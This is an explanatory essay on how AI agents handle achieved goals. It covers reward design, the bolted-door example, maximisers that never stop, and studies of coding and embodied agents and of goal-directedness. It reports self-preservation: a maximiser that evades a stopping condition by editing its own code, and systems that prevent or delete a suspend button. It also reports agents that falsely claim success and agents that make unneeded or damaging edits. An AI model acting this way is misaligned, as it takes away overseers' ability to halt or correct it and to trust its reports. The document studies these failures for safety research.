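The designer of a BDI program decides what happens to an achieved goal by writing a rule for it. Many AI systems have no such rule. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and trains the agent to collect as much reward as it can. A designer can also write the objective as a formula in temporal logic and look for an agent that is likely to make the formula true. The designer has to translate an instruction such as "shut the door" into a reward or a formula, and translations that look equivalent can lead to very different behaviour once the door is shut.

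### Paying an agent to shut a door

One way to translate the goal of a shut door into a reward is to reward the agent at the first step when the door is shut and then end the task. Another is to reward it at every step when the door is shut. The single reward treats the goal roughly as an intention, which ends once it is achieved. The repeated reward is closer to the evaluative view, because a shut door is as desirable after the agent has shut it as before.

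Suppose the designer pays 1 for every step with the door shut, and a reward counts for 0.9 times as much for each step the agent has to wait for it. If the door is shut, there is a probability of 0.2 that the wind will open it by the next step. If it is open, the agent can spend a step shutting it, at a cost of 1. Let S be the value of starting with a shut door and shutting it again after every gust, and let O be the value of starting with an open one:

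S = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × S + 0.2 × O)

O = −1 + 0.9 × S

Substituting for O gives S = 0.82 + 0.882 × S, so S = 0.82 / 0.118, or about 6.95. An agent that left the door open after the first gust would get only 1 / 0.28, or about 3.57, so an agent does better by behaving like the guard.

Now suppose the agent can bolt the door permanently shut for a one-time penalty of 2. The rewards 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so bolting the door is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The agent therefore bolts it, and would do so for any penalty below about 3.05. If the probability of a gust were only 0.1 per step, shutting the door as needed would be worth about 8.35, and the agent would not bolt it.

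An open door reduces the agent's reward by the same amount whether the wind or a person opened it. The agent may therefore bolt the door, which the designer may never have considered. The bolt would also stop a cleaner from opening the door to let the floor dry, and the reward doesn't penalize this.

An agent with a single payment has no use for the bolt. Say the payment is 5. Starting from an open door, shutting it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent shuts it and the task ends. Even if the agent could go on acting, bolting the door would cost 2 and earn nothing. (The payment has to be more than 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, because otherwise the agent does better by never shutting the door at all.)

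It matters that the agent can collect this reward only once. If the designer gave a reward of 5 for *every* shutting, and opening the door carried no penalty, the agent would do best to open the door itself. Starting from an open door, reopening it straight away after each reward is worth about 18.4, compared with about 8.3 for waiting for the wind to open it.

### Formulas and composite goals

A formula specifies which courses of events count as success, but it leaves out costs unless the designer includes them. Suppose an agent cares only about the probability that its formula comes true. Its door is shut, and it can either bolt the door or shut it again each time a gust blows it open.

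| Formula | Best chance without the bolt | Chance with the bolt | Does the agent bolt the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is shut at some time (◇shut) | 1 | 1 | It makes no difference |
| The door is shut now and at each of the next ten steps | 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11 | 1 | Yes |
| The door is always shut (□shut) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Whenever the door is open, it is shut again later (□◇shut) | 1 | 1 | It makes no difference |

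The agent with the goal □shut would bolt the door whether the bolt cost 2 or 2,000, but the agent with the reward would bolt it only up to a cost of 3.05. The strict maintenance goal is therefore riskier than it looks. A designer who wants a guard that shuts the door after each gust should use the last formula, with a time limit for each shutting.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a simple class of formulas as goals for AI agents. Each basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and whether the agent has to reach one of them now, at the next step or eventually. The states can include what the agent is doing, so a designer can distinguish a door that the agent pushes shut from one that the wind slams. Designers can also combine basic goals in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a robot has to deal with a faulty machine by either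 carrying out a fixed series of repairs, each with the right result, or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. An optimal agent maximises the probability of achieving this composite goal, so it looks for the engineer if the repair is likely to go wrong.

Because these goals don't include "always", a designer can't ask for the door to stay shut forever, but can ask for it to be shut at each of the next ten steps by combining ten "next" goals. An "eventually" goal stops affecting what the agent does once it comes true, so a designer who wants the agent to stop then, and not to bolt the door or open it again, has to add a penalty for acting or a rule that ends the task.

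Richens and colleagues use "goal" for an instruction that somebody gives the agent, so their definition doesn't require the agent to want anything. They prove that an agent which does well on long enough composite goals must have learnt a model of its surroundings, which an observer can recover from its choices. The recovery works by offering the agent pairs of alternatives and seeing which it pursues. For the wind, if the agent is optimal on all goals with up to 101 steps in sequence, the error is at most √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 0.06. So an agent that is good at long tasks has in effect learnt how often the wind blows, which is what it needs to know to see the point of a bolt. (The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a bolt that nobody can undo.)

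### Goals to finish and goals to respect

Most useful systems need goals of both kinds. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's goals into transient goals, which it can set aside once it has reached its target, and invariant goals, which it must respect continuously and never completes. A self-driving car has the transient goal of reaching its destination and the invariant goal of never colliding with anything. With only the invariant goal, the car could stay in the garage. With only the transient goal, it could drive through a crowd. (Unlike the definition of "transient goal" in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Sifakis's also covers what the agent should do on success, which is the part that matters to a designer.)

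An agent can also start with a goal it believes is already satisfied, called an invariant goal. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes such an agent. Whatever it senses, it chooses actions after which it will still believe the goal is satisfied at the next step, and so at every later step. This is consistent with claim (b), that no one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds, because the agent is set on the goal being satisfied at the next step. But a program that deleted every goal it believed satisfied would delete this one before the agent acted.

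### Why a maximiser may never finish

The example so far assumes that the agent can see whether the door is shut. Real agents have to rely on sensors, memory and inference, so even a goal that looks easy is hard to complete.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if the door is shut at dawn and 0 if it isn't. Its expected reward is the probability that the door will be shut at dawn. After shutting the door, the agent estimates this probability at 99.9 per cent. The latch may be faulty or the sensor may be wrong, so checking again would raise the probability slightly. If there is no penalty for checking, the agent expects more reward from checking again than from stopping. The same is true of checking a third time, adding a bolt, adding a second bolt and replacing the sensor.

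*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave an early version of this argument. An agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to test whether it had made 32 that met the specification. Each test would bring less benefit than the one before, but the agent would continue unless some other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the argument, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the book, gives it for an agent that makes ten paperclips.

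Soares (2017) concludes in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that maximising an expected score can make a bounded goal open-ended. His example is from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom's score doesn't increase once the cauldron is full, so the task looks limited. But a broom that maximises its expected score, and is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, will keep fetching water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

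The argument also shows a gap in the definitions. Whether goals are intentions, persistent goals or dispositions to form intentions, an agent stops working when it *believes* it has succeeded. If an agent has only probabilities, finite evidence won't raise its probability of success from 99.9 per cent to 100, so the definitions don't determine when it stops unless somebody decides how high a probability counts as belief.

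### Ways to make it stop

The simplest reply is to penalize effort, which Bostrom's version already allows. The planning textbook calls this kind of requirement, such as using as little fuel or time as possible, a resource goal. Suppose each check finds and corrects half of the remaining mistakes. If the probability that the door is shut starts at 99.9 per cent, the first check adds 0.0005, the second adds 0.00025, and so on. If a shut door is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.0001, the agent stops after three checks. With the same penalty, it stops after 13 if a shut door is worth 1,000.

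So small penalties are enough to end the checking, provided that the designer has included the right ones. Checking a latch might use a little electricity, but locking the cleaner out doesn't lower the agent's score unless someone has included a penalty for it. Soares makes this point about the broom, whose score leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. An agent that is penalized for effort will also prefer one drastic safeguard to many small ones when the drastic one takes less effort, as the bolt did.

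Another reply is to limit the task with a deadline. A ceiling on the score isn't enough, since the broom's score already had one. If all that matters is whether the door is shut at nine, nothing the agent does after nine can affect its score. It then has no reason to check the door, because a check is useful only if the agent can still correct what it finds. Before nine, though, the agent has as much reason as ever to add safeguards. The designer must also reward the agent for the door being shut rather than for its confidence that the door was shut, or it could start checking again at one minute past. A deadline also suits the messenger better than a guard who has to work every night.

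A designer could instead ask for an agent that satisfices, meaning one that accepts any plan that is good enough. Engineers routinely set such thresholds. Sifakis says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or roughly one failure in 11,000 years, which he thinks AI components can't currently achieve. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the agent that has shut its door can stop once it is 99 per cent sure the door is shut. It doesn't also have to be sure of that estimate, because its program only compares the estimate with the threshold.

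"Good enough" permits more than the designer intended. Fastening six bolts also meets the threshold, and so does building a second machine that maximises. The definition of a competent agent that Richens and colleagues use likewise sets no upper limit on effort. It requires only that an agent achieve its goals at least a certain fraction as often as an optimal agent would. A satisficer also needs a rule for cases where no modest plan reaches 99 per cent. If the rule is to get as close as possible, the agent becomes a maximiser whenever the task is hard.

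Finally, the designer can build in a stopping condition that halts the program when the probability passes 99 per cent. Agent programs that delete achieved goals do something similar. A stopping condition works for a program that can't foresee the halt or do anything about it. A more capable agent that still maximises its score may treat the condition as an obstacle, because halting at 99 per cent means giving up the chance of 99.9. If it can change its own code or leave another program running in its place, it has a reason to do so.

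Soares discusses the same difficulty with a button that suspends the system. If the system scores higher when it keeps running, it has an incentive to prevent people from pressing the button. One proposal is to adjust the score so that the system expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses it. But Soares points out that this is equivalent to having the system assign probability 0 to a press. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button as dead code. In 2017 he knew of no method that let operators suspend the system, gave it no incentive to influence them, and gave it a reason to keep the button working.

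These replies work best in combination. An agent with a deadline, a penalty for effort and limited ability to affect its surroundings has little to gain from a second bolt. Each reply still requires the designer to foresee what the agent might do, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

### Agents that carry on too long

A developer gives an agent built on a language model a task in words, and the model's output determines when the agent stops. Such agents don't usually calculate the probability of success and maximise it, so experiments are needed to find out how well they stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. A termination miss is continuing after producing the final answer, and premature termination is stopping before meeting the task's end conditions.

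Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long coding agents continue after solving a problem. They used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real software issues, and saved the agent's changes to the code after every step. Later they ran each version through the official tests, which the agents never saw. They could then count the steps between the first correct version and the end of the run. On the Verified set of 500 tasks, the medians for successful runs were:

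| Model | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

In the settings where Cim and colleagues classified the agents' steps, 48 to 63 per cent of the extra steps went on verification, such as running tests. This looks like the residual-doubt argument in practice, but it doesn't show that the agents should have stopped sooner. They couldn't see the official tests, so they couldn't know exactly when to stop, and they had good reason to doubt their first attempts. The first edit was wrong in 18 per cent of Qwen3-Coder's runs that eventually reached a correct version, and in 62 per cent of such runs by Seed-OSS on a harder benchmark. But continuing sometimes did harm. In 1 to 8 per cent of runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke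 it and finished with a wrong one.

A cleaner test is to give an agent a goal that already holds. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 SWE-bench issues, applied the correct fix to each, and then asked agents to resolve the issue. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. Agents often changed the code even after finding that the issue was already fixed.

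If the agents' goal had been for the issue to be resolved, they should have stopped once they found it resolved. They behaved more as if they had what van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a perform goal, here the goal of changing the code. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training caused this, because most training tasks require a change.

The wording of the task greatly affected how often the agents left the code alone. When the instructions told them to reproduce the problem and then either fix it or abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 80.5 per cent of cases, up from 65, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5 per cent, up from 60.5. Telling the agents only to reproduce the problem first did not change Sonnet's rate and reduced GPT-5.4 mini's to 47.5 per cent. The fix-or-abstain instructions also led the agents to wrongly leave the code alone more often when the existing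 fix was faulty. In 150 such cases, Sonnet's rate of this error rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 77.3 to 93.6.

Acting on an achieved goal can also undo it. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on screenshots of on-off switches, with half of the instructions asking for the state the switch was already in. In those cases, tapping the switch would undo what the user wanted. All the agents tended to tap regardless, and most, including GPT-5, got fewer than half of the instructions right overall. Some of these errors occurred because the agent failed to find the switch on the screen. Training agents to compare the current state with the desired one before acting, as Minsky's difference-engine does at every step, improved accuracy by more than 30 per cent.

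### Agents that stop too soon

On long tasks, AI systems often stop before the task is finished. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded at 78.6 per cent of tasks at the 64K workload size but only 8.1 per cent at 1M, the longest. Between those sizes, the median share of its allowance left unused rose from 18.1 to 96.1 per cent. In one long task, a GPT model stopped after 11 of 81 required pages, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts.

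Agents may also mistake part of a task for the whole. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a research project to carry out. It wrote a hypothesis in about 65 seconds and announced that it was ready for its next instruction, without running any of the experiments, which all belonged to later stages. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, the agent achieved the first goal in a sequence and behaved as if it had achieved the whole sequence.

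An agent that stops early may have failed to find a route to a solution, rather than being quick to think it has succeeded. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting on behalf of patients often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't, but they didn't finish mainly because they couldn't find the route. With a verified route, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 91.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.8, and Muse Spark 1.2 passed 97.2 per cent, up from 44.0. The software around the model also affects success. On 50 finance tasks in *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18 per cent of the time in one configuration and 84 per cent in another. An early stop can therefore reflect the model's abilities and the software around it as well as its goals.

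More reasoning doesn't obviously help. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write a whole software project, the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished too early in 49 per cent of tasks, apparently because it reasoned that its code worked instead of running it. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect from varying how much GPT-5.4 mini reasoned about issues that were already fixed.

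Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured success and the recognition of success separately. They ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only what was in front of them and had to end each episode with a report on the state of the task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4 and 39.9 per cent. But Doubao both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1 per cent of episodes, compared with only 17.4 per cent for InternVL. In about half of the episodes where InternVL achieved the required state, it kept going, mostly moving around, until it ran out of steps.

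Other models made the opposite mistake: Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, falsely reported success in 69.9 per cent of episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54 per cent. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether these agents misjudged the situation or used the report to end the episode. When the researchers added signals for blocked paths and objects out of reach, Sonnet's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes it ended without any report rose by 8.5 points.

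A common recommendation is to write down what counts as finished. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agent systems, advises designers to define completion criteria for the whole task and to have agents check them against the overall state, not just the last step. This should help the agent that stopped at a hypothesis, but it won't help an agent that misreads the state. The partly fixed issues also show that a clearer permission to stop can replace one error with the other.

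### Choosing a definition for the job

The dispositional definition is the most useful one for deciding what should happen if success is reversed. It also suggests a test in which the designer lets the agent shut a door, reopens it and sees what the agent does. A designer who tests only whether the agent shuts the door can't tell an agent that will keep it shut from one that will stop after shutting it once. The test should include cases where a cleaner opens the door and cases where the wind does, since the designer probably wants different responses.

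Treating goals as intentions helps the designer decide when an agent should release its resources and take on other work. The designer then has to list the conditions for giving up and decide how confident the agent must be before it counts a task as done. Neither intentions nor dispositions help with the price of the bolt, which calls for a ranking of outcomes, as on the evaluative view, that includes what other people lose. Temporal logic is best for stating how long the door must stay shut and whether a single gust counts as failure.

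None of the definitions determines how much doubt is acceptable. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is different for a garden shed and a bank vault. The definitions also don't determine whether training will produce an agent that pursues the objective its designer wrote down, or why someone said "shut the door". If she wanted to keep out a draught, the agent can leave the door open once the wind drops, but if she wanted to keep out burglars, it can't.

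## Deciding whether a trained system has a goal

An agent trained on an objective need not have that objective as its goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent aiming for the coin would have behaved the same way and received the same reward as one aiming for the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end.

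We can't infer an agent's goal from its training objective. We can instead test how well a supposed goal predicts the agent's behavior, consider what the agent would do if the goal were certain to be achieved anyway, or look for something inside the agent that represents a target.

### Predicting what the agent will do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended predicting what a complicated system will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what such an agent would do given its beliefs and goals. He called this the intentional stance. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Dennett's view is that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

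MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with some cheese to its left or right. It notices where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The supposed goal is a utility function U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Since a mouse can aim at cheese without being good at getting it, they don't only compare it with a perfect cheese-seeker. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and subtract the score for guessing at random:

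MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the mouse has when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies π* that are as random as possible. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor is a policy that does the same, and its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has 0. These values add up over several decisions, so a longer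 task can provide more evidence of a goal.

If the guard shuts his door after 95 out of 100 gusts, the same formula gives him a score of about 0.49 per gust for the goal of a shut door. If the messenger shuts hers after only 5, she gets the same score, because the measure treats reliably avoiding an outcome like reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. But a score of −0.49 would suggest that the messenger is trying to keep the door open, when she just doesn't want to get up. To describe her correctly, we would have to include the effort of shutting the door in the utility function, and we can't learn that from the formula.

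On a calm night, the door will stay shut whether the guard stands still or leans on it, so the measure can't detect his goal. A system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is no goal. An agent with an easy goal also scores low, even if it pursues it optimally. In their simulated grid world, an optimal agent's score for a goal fell when they enlarged the area that counted as success from one square to four, because many policies would then have done well.

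The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target, and they note that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The measure also cannot always separate means from ends. They prove that if an agent's actions affect its final target only through something else, the agent scores at least as high for that other thing as for the target. If the messenger gets paid only when the door is shut, she will seem to care about the door at least as much as about the money.

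On the original CoinRun levels, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level predict the agent's behaviour equally well, so only changing the level can distinguish between them.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues build such changes into their definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, suppose a woman waters her plants, but would no longer want to if they were bound to grow anyway. By this definition, she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

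Suppose the messenger gets 5 if her door is shut, and the effort of shutting it subtracts 1. Shutting it is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, and standing still is worth 0. If the door were going to be shut whatever she did, standing still would be worth 5 and she would no longer act, so she intends the door to be shut. Shutting it also makes the hinges squeak. If they were going to squeak anyway, but the door would stay open unless she shut it, standing still would still be worth 0. She would shut the door all the same, so she doesn't intend the squeak. Under the same definition, the man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern doesn't intend the inhabitants' deaths, because he would still pump to earn his wages if they were going to die anyway.

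An agent can have several reasons that are not enough on their own. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a woman gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. They therefore allow a set of outcomes Y to be intended together. An agent with policy π intends Y if there is another policy π′ such that

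E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set would do. The last condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which she gets as a side effect. A similar condition excludes luck, so the agent doesn't intend an outcome in circumstances where it would have happened whatever the agent did.

This version of the definition requires us to know the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we hold the outcome fixed and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always takes the best available action, no matter how its environment changes, and that departs from its usual policy only to gain something.

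The behavioural version turns the puzzle about achieved goals into a test. According to claim (b), no one is set on bringing about what they believe is already the case. So if an agent notices that it has been given what it was supposedly set on, it should stop trying to get it. If it carries on as before, it was set on something else. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't what it intended. An agent trained on levels with coins in various places no longer went to the end when it found a coin in front of it.

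Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4, telling it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long, yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, GPT-4 agreed that this was a great choice and gave no more hints, but it kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. These were single demonstrations, but they show how the test distinguishes the intended word from another fruit the user might have named.

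The coding agents that edited software after someone had already fixed it were in effect taking this test, and many of them failed.

We can also vary how long the guarantee lasts. Suppose the guard and the messenger learn, before either has shut a door, that something will happen whatever they do:

| What will happen anyway | Messenger | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The door will be shut at nine, but may open later | Stops | Keeps watching the door |
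| The door will be shut from now until dawn | Stops | Stops |
| The hinges will squeak | Carries on | Carries on |

The guarantee that makes an agent stop shows what it was after, including for how long.

By this test, the player of the linked video games intends to hit target 1, since he would have no reason to aim at it if his missile were certain to hit it anyway. Bratman denies that the player intends this. But Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. Their definition seems closer to our ordinary notion of a goal than to Bratman's notion of a plan.

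Both means and ends pass the test. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. We can tell means from ends by comparing what the robot does when each is guaranteed. If it is sure to have beans, it still operates the coffee machine, but if the coffee is sure to arrive, it has no reason to get beans or operate the machine.

A bigger problem is that a guarantee can change an agent's behaviour for the wrong reason. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. This seems to imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intervention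 changed its priorities instead of revealing them, much as a fink removes a disposition when someone tests for it.

The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is warm anyway, so by the behavioural definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but think it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

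### Separating effort from ability

A mouse with a cold may be set on getting the cheese but head the right way only 60 per cent of the time. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, it scores just 0.02. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate how hard a model tries from how much it can do. They define goal-directedness as

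GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 18 by making full use of its abilities. If it reaches 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A clumsy model still scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

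Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's full ability by splitting each task into smaller ones and testing the model on those separately. In one tower-building task, the models could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful model would take several and average them. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights equally well while building. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with distractions.

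"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks such as measuring blocks and building towers, with 30 runs per setting and at most five blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each block once and built a poor tower.

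The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below its estimated ability.

A model with a low score may still have a goal, because Everitt and colleagues measure only how far it pursues the goal in its instructions. Its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, just as a person who measures each block once may be balancing accuracy against time. The guarantee test might reveal these other goals. If a model took more measurements once it knew that its answer would be the same length anyway, brevity was one of its goals.

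### Dropping a finished goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep to the goal they were given and drop a temporary goal once they achieve it. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, usually with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, it first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal, for instance until the fund was worth $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions. It had to check the fund's value itself and recognise when it had reached the target.

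Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. A model that put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies when nothing distracted it, but only 60 per cent after the profit phase, had a drift of 0.2 through action. Failing to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier counted as drift through inaction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 trading quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost entirely stopped buying high-emission shares but often kept the ones it had, at least when nobody was pressing it to pursue profit. In the terms of agent programs, it had dropped the temporary goal without fully resuming the original one.

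A model that keeps buying profitable shares might have adopted profit as a goal in its own right, or it might be repeating its earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for repetition. When they replaced the whole profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced only the model's own earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. They call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If repetition is the explanation, the model is more like the man who paces whenever the telephone rings than someone with a new goal. We could check by telling the model that the fund will make the same profit whatever it buys. A model aiming at profit would then have no reason to prefer the high-emission shares.

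The models' own reports mostly agreed with their behaviour. When Arike and colleagues also pressured the models to pursue profit after the switch, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal other than its original one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Developers have since replaced the models used in this study and in the one by Everitt and colleagues. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

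### Looking inside

Behaviour can mislead us about whether a system has a goal, and better experiments may not fix this. A system may fail to reach its goal because it misunderstands its situation, or behave well because good behaviour serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal states as well as its actions. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and could see the whole grid. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from fully open to a maze.

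The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, it still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learnt to associate keys with progress in games.

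To look inside the model, the researchers trained probes, small programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified what was in each square about 70 per cent of the time and placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. Its output gave an approximate map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, so many of the model's mistakes might be sensible steps towards a goal that it had slightly misplaced. Some of the matches could be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the map, so the map can't be exactly what guides it.

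Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned about the problem, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

These results show that the model represents where the goal square is and something of how it will get there. They don't yet show that it represents the square *as a target*, because a model that only had to describe the grid would also need to represent the square's location. In Minsky's difference-engine, the stored description counts as a goal because of how the engine uses it. To find something similar in a language model, researchers would have to change the represented target and see the behaviour change with it. When Arghal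 and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They regard the causal link as an open problem.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and another model might fit it differently.

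One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it might want the cheese now or later. Unless we define the goal exactly, we can't tell which of these the mouse is directed towards, and exact definitions are impractical outside toy examples. Another reason is that real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

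Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal, because two systems can have the same goal but work in completely different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then used classifiers to try to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance.

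Finally, they argue that Dennett's view doesn't help anyone who wants an objective measure. On that view, a goal is part of an interpretation that predicts well, but several interpretations may predict equally well, so none of them identifies *the* goal.

A defender can answer much of this. Changing the situation can settle many questions about how specific a goal is. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a meal of seeds, its goal was probably food rather than cheese in particular. If no change would separate two descriptions of the goal, perhaps there is no fact about which is right, but that makes the goal vague rather than a matter of opinion. The difficulty of calculating what two competing mice will do comes from our methods, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. Running each of the networks on a few examples would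 presumably reveal which task it had learnt. The experiment is good evidence that those classifiers couldn't identify a task from a network's raw settings, but little evidence about whether probes could identify it from the network's activity while it works.

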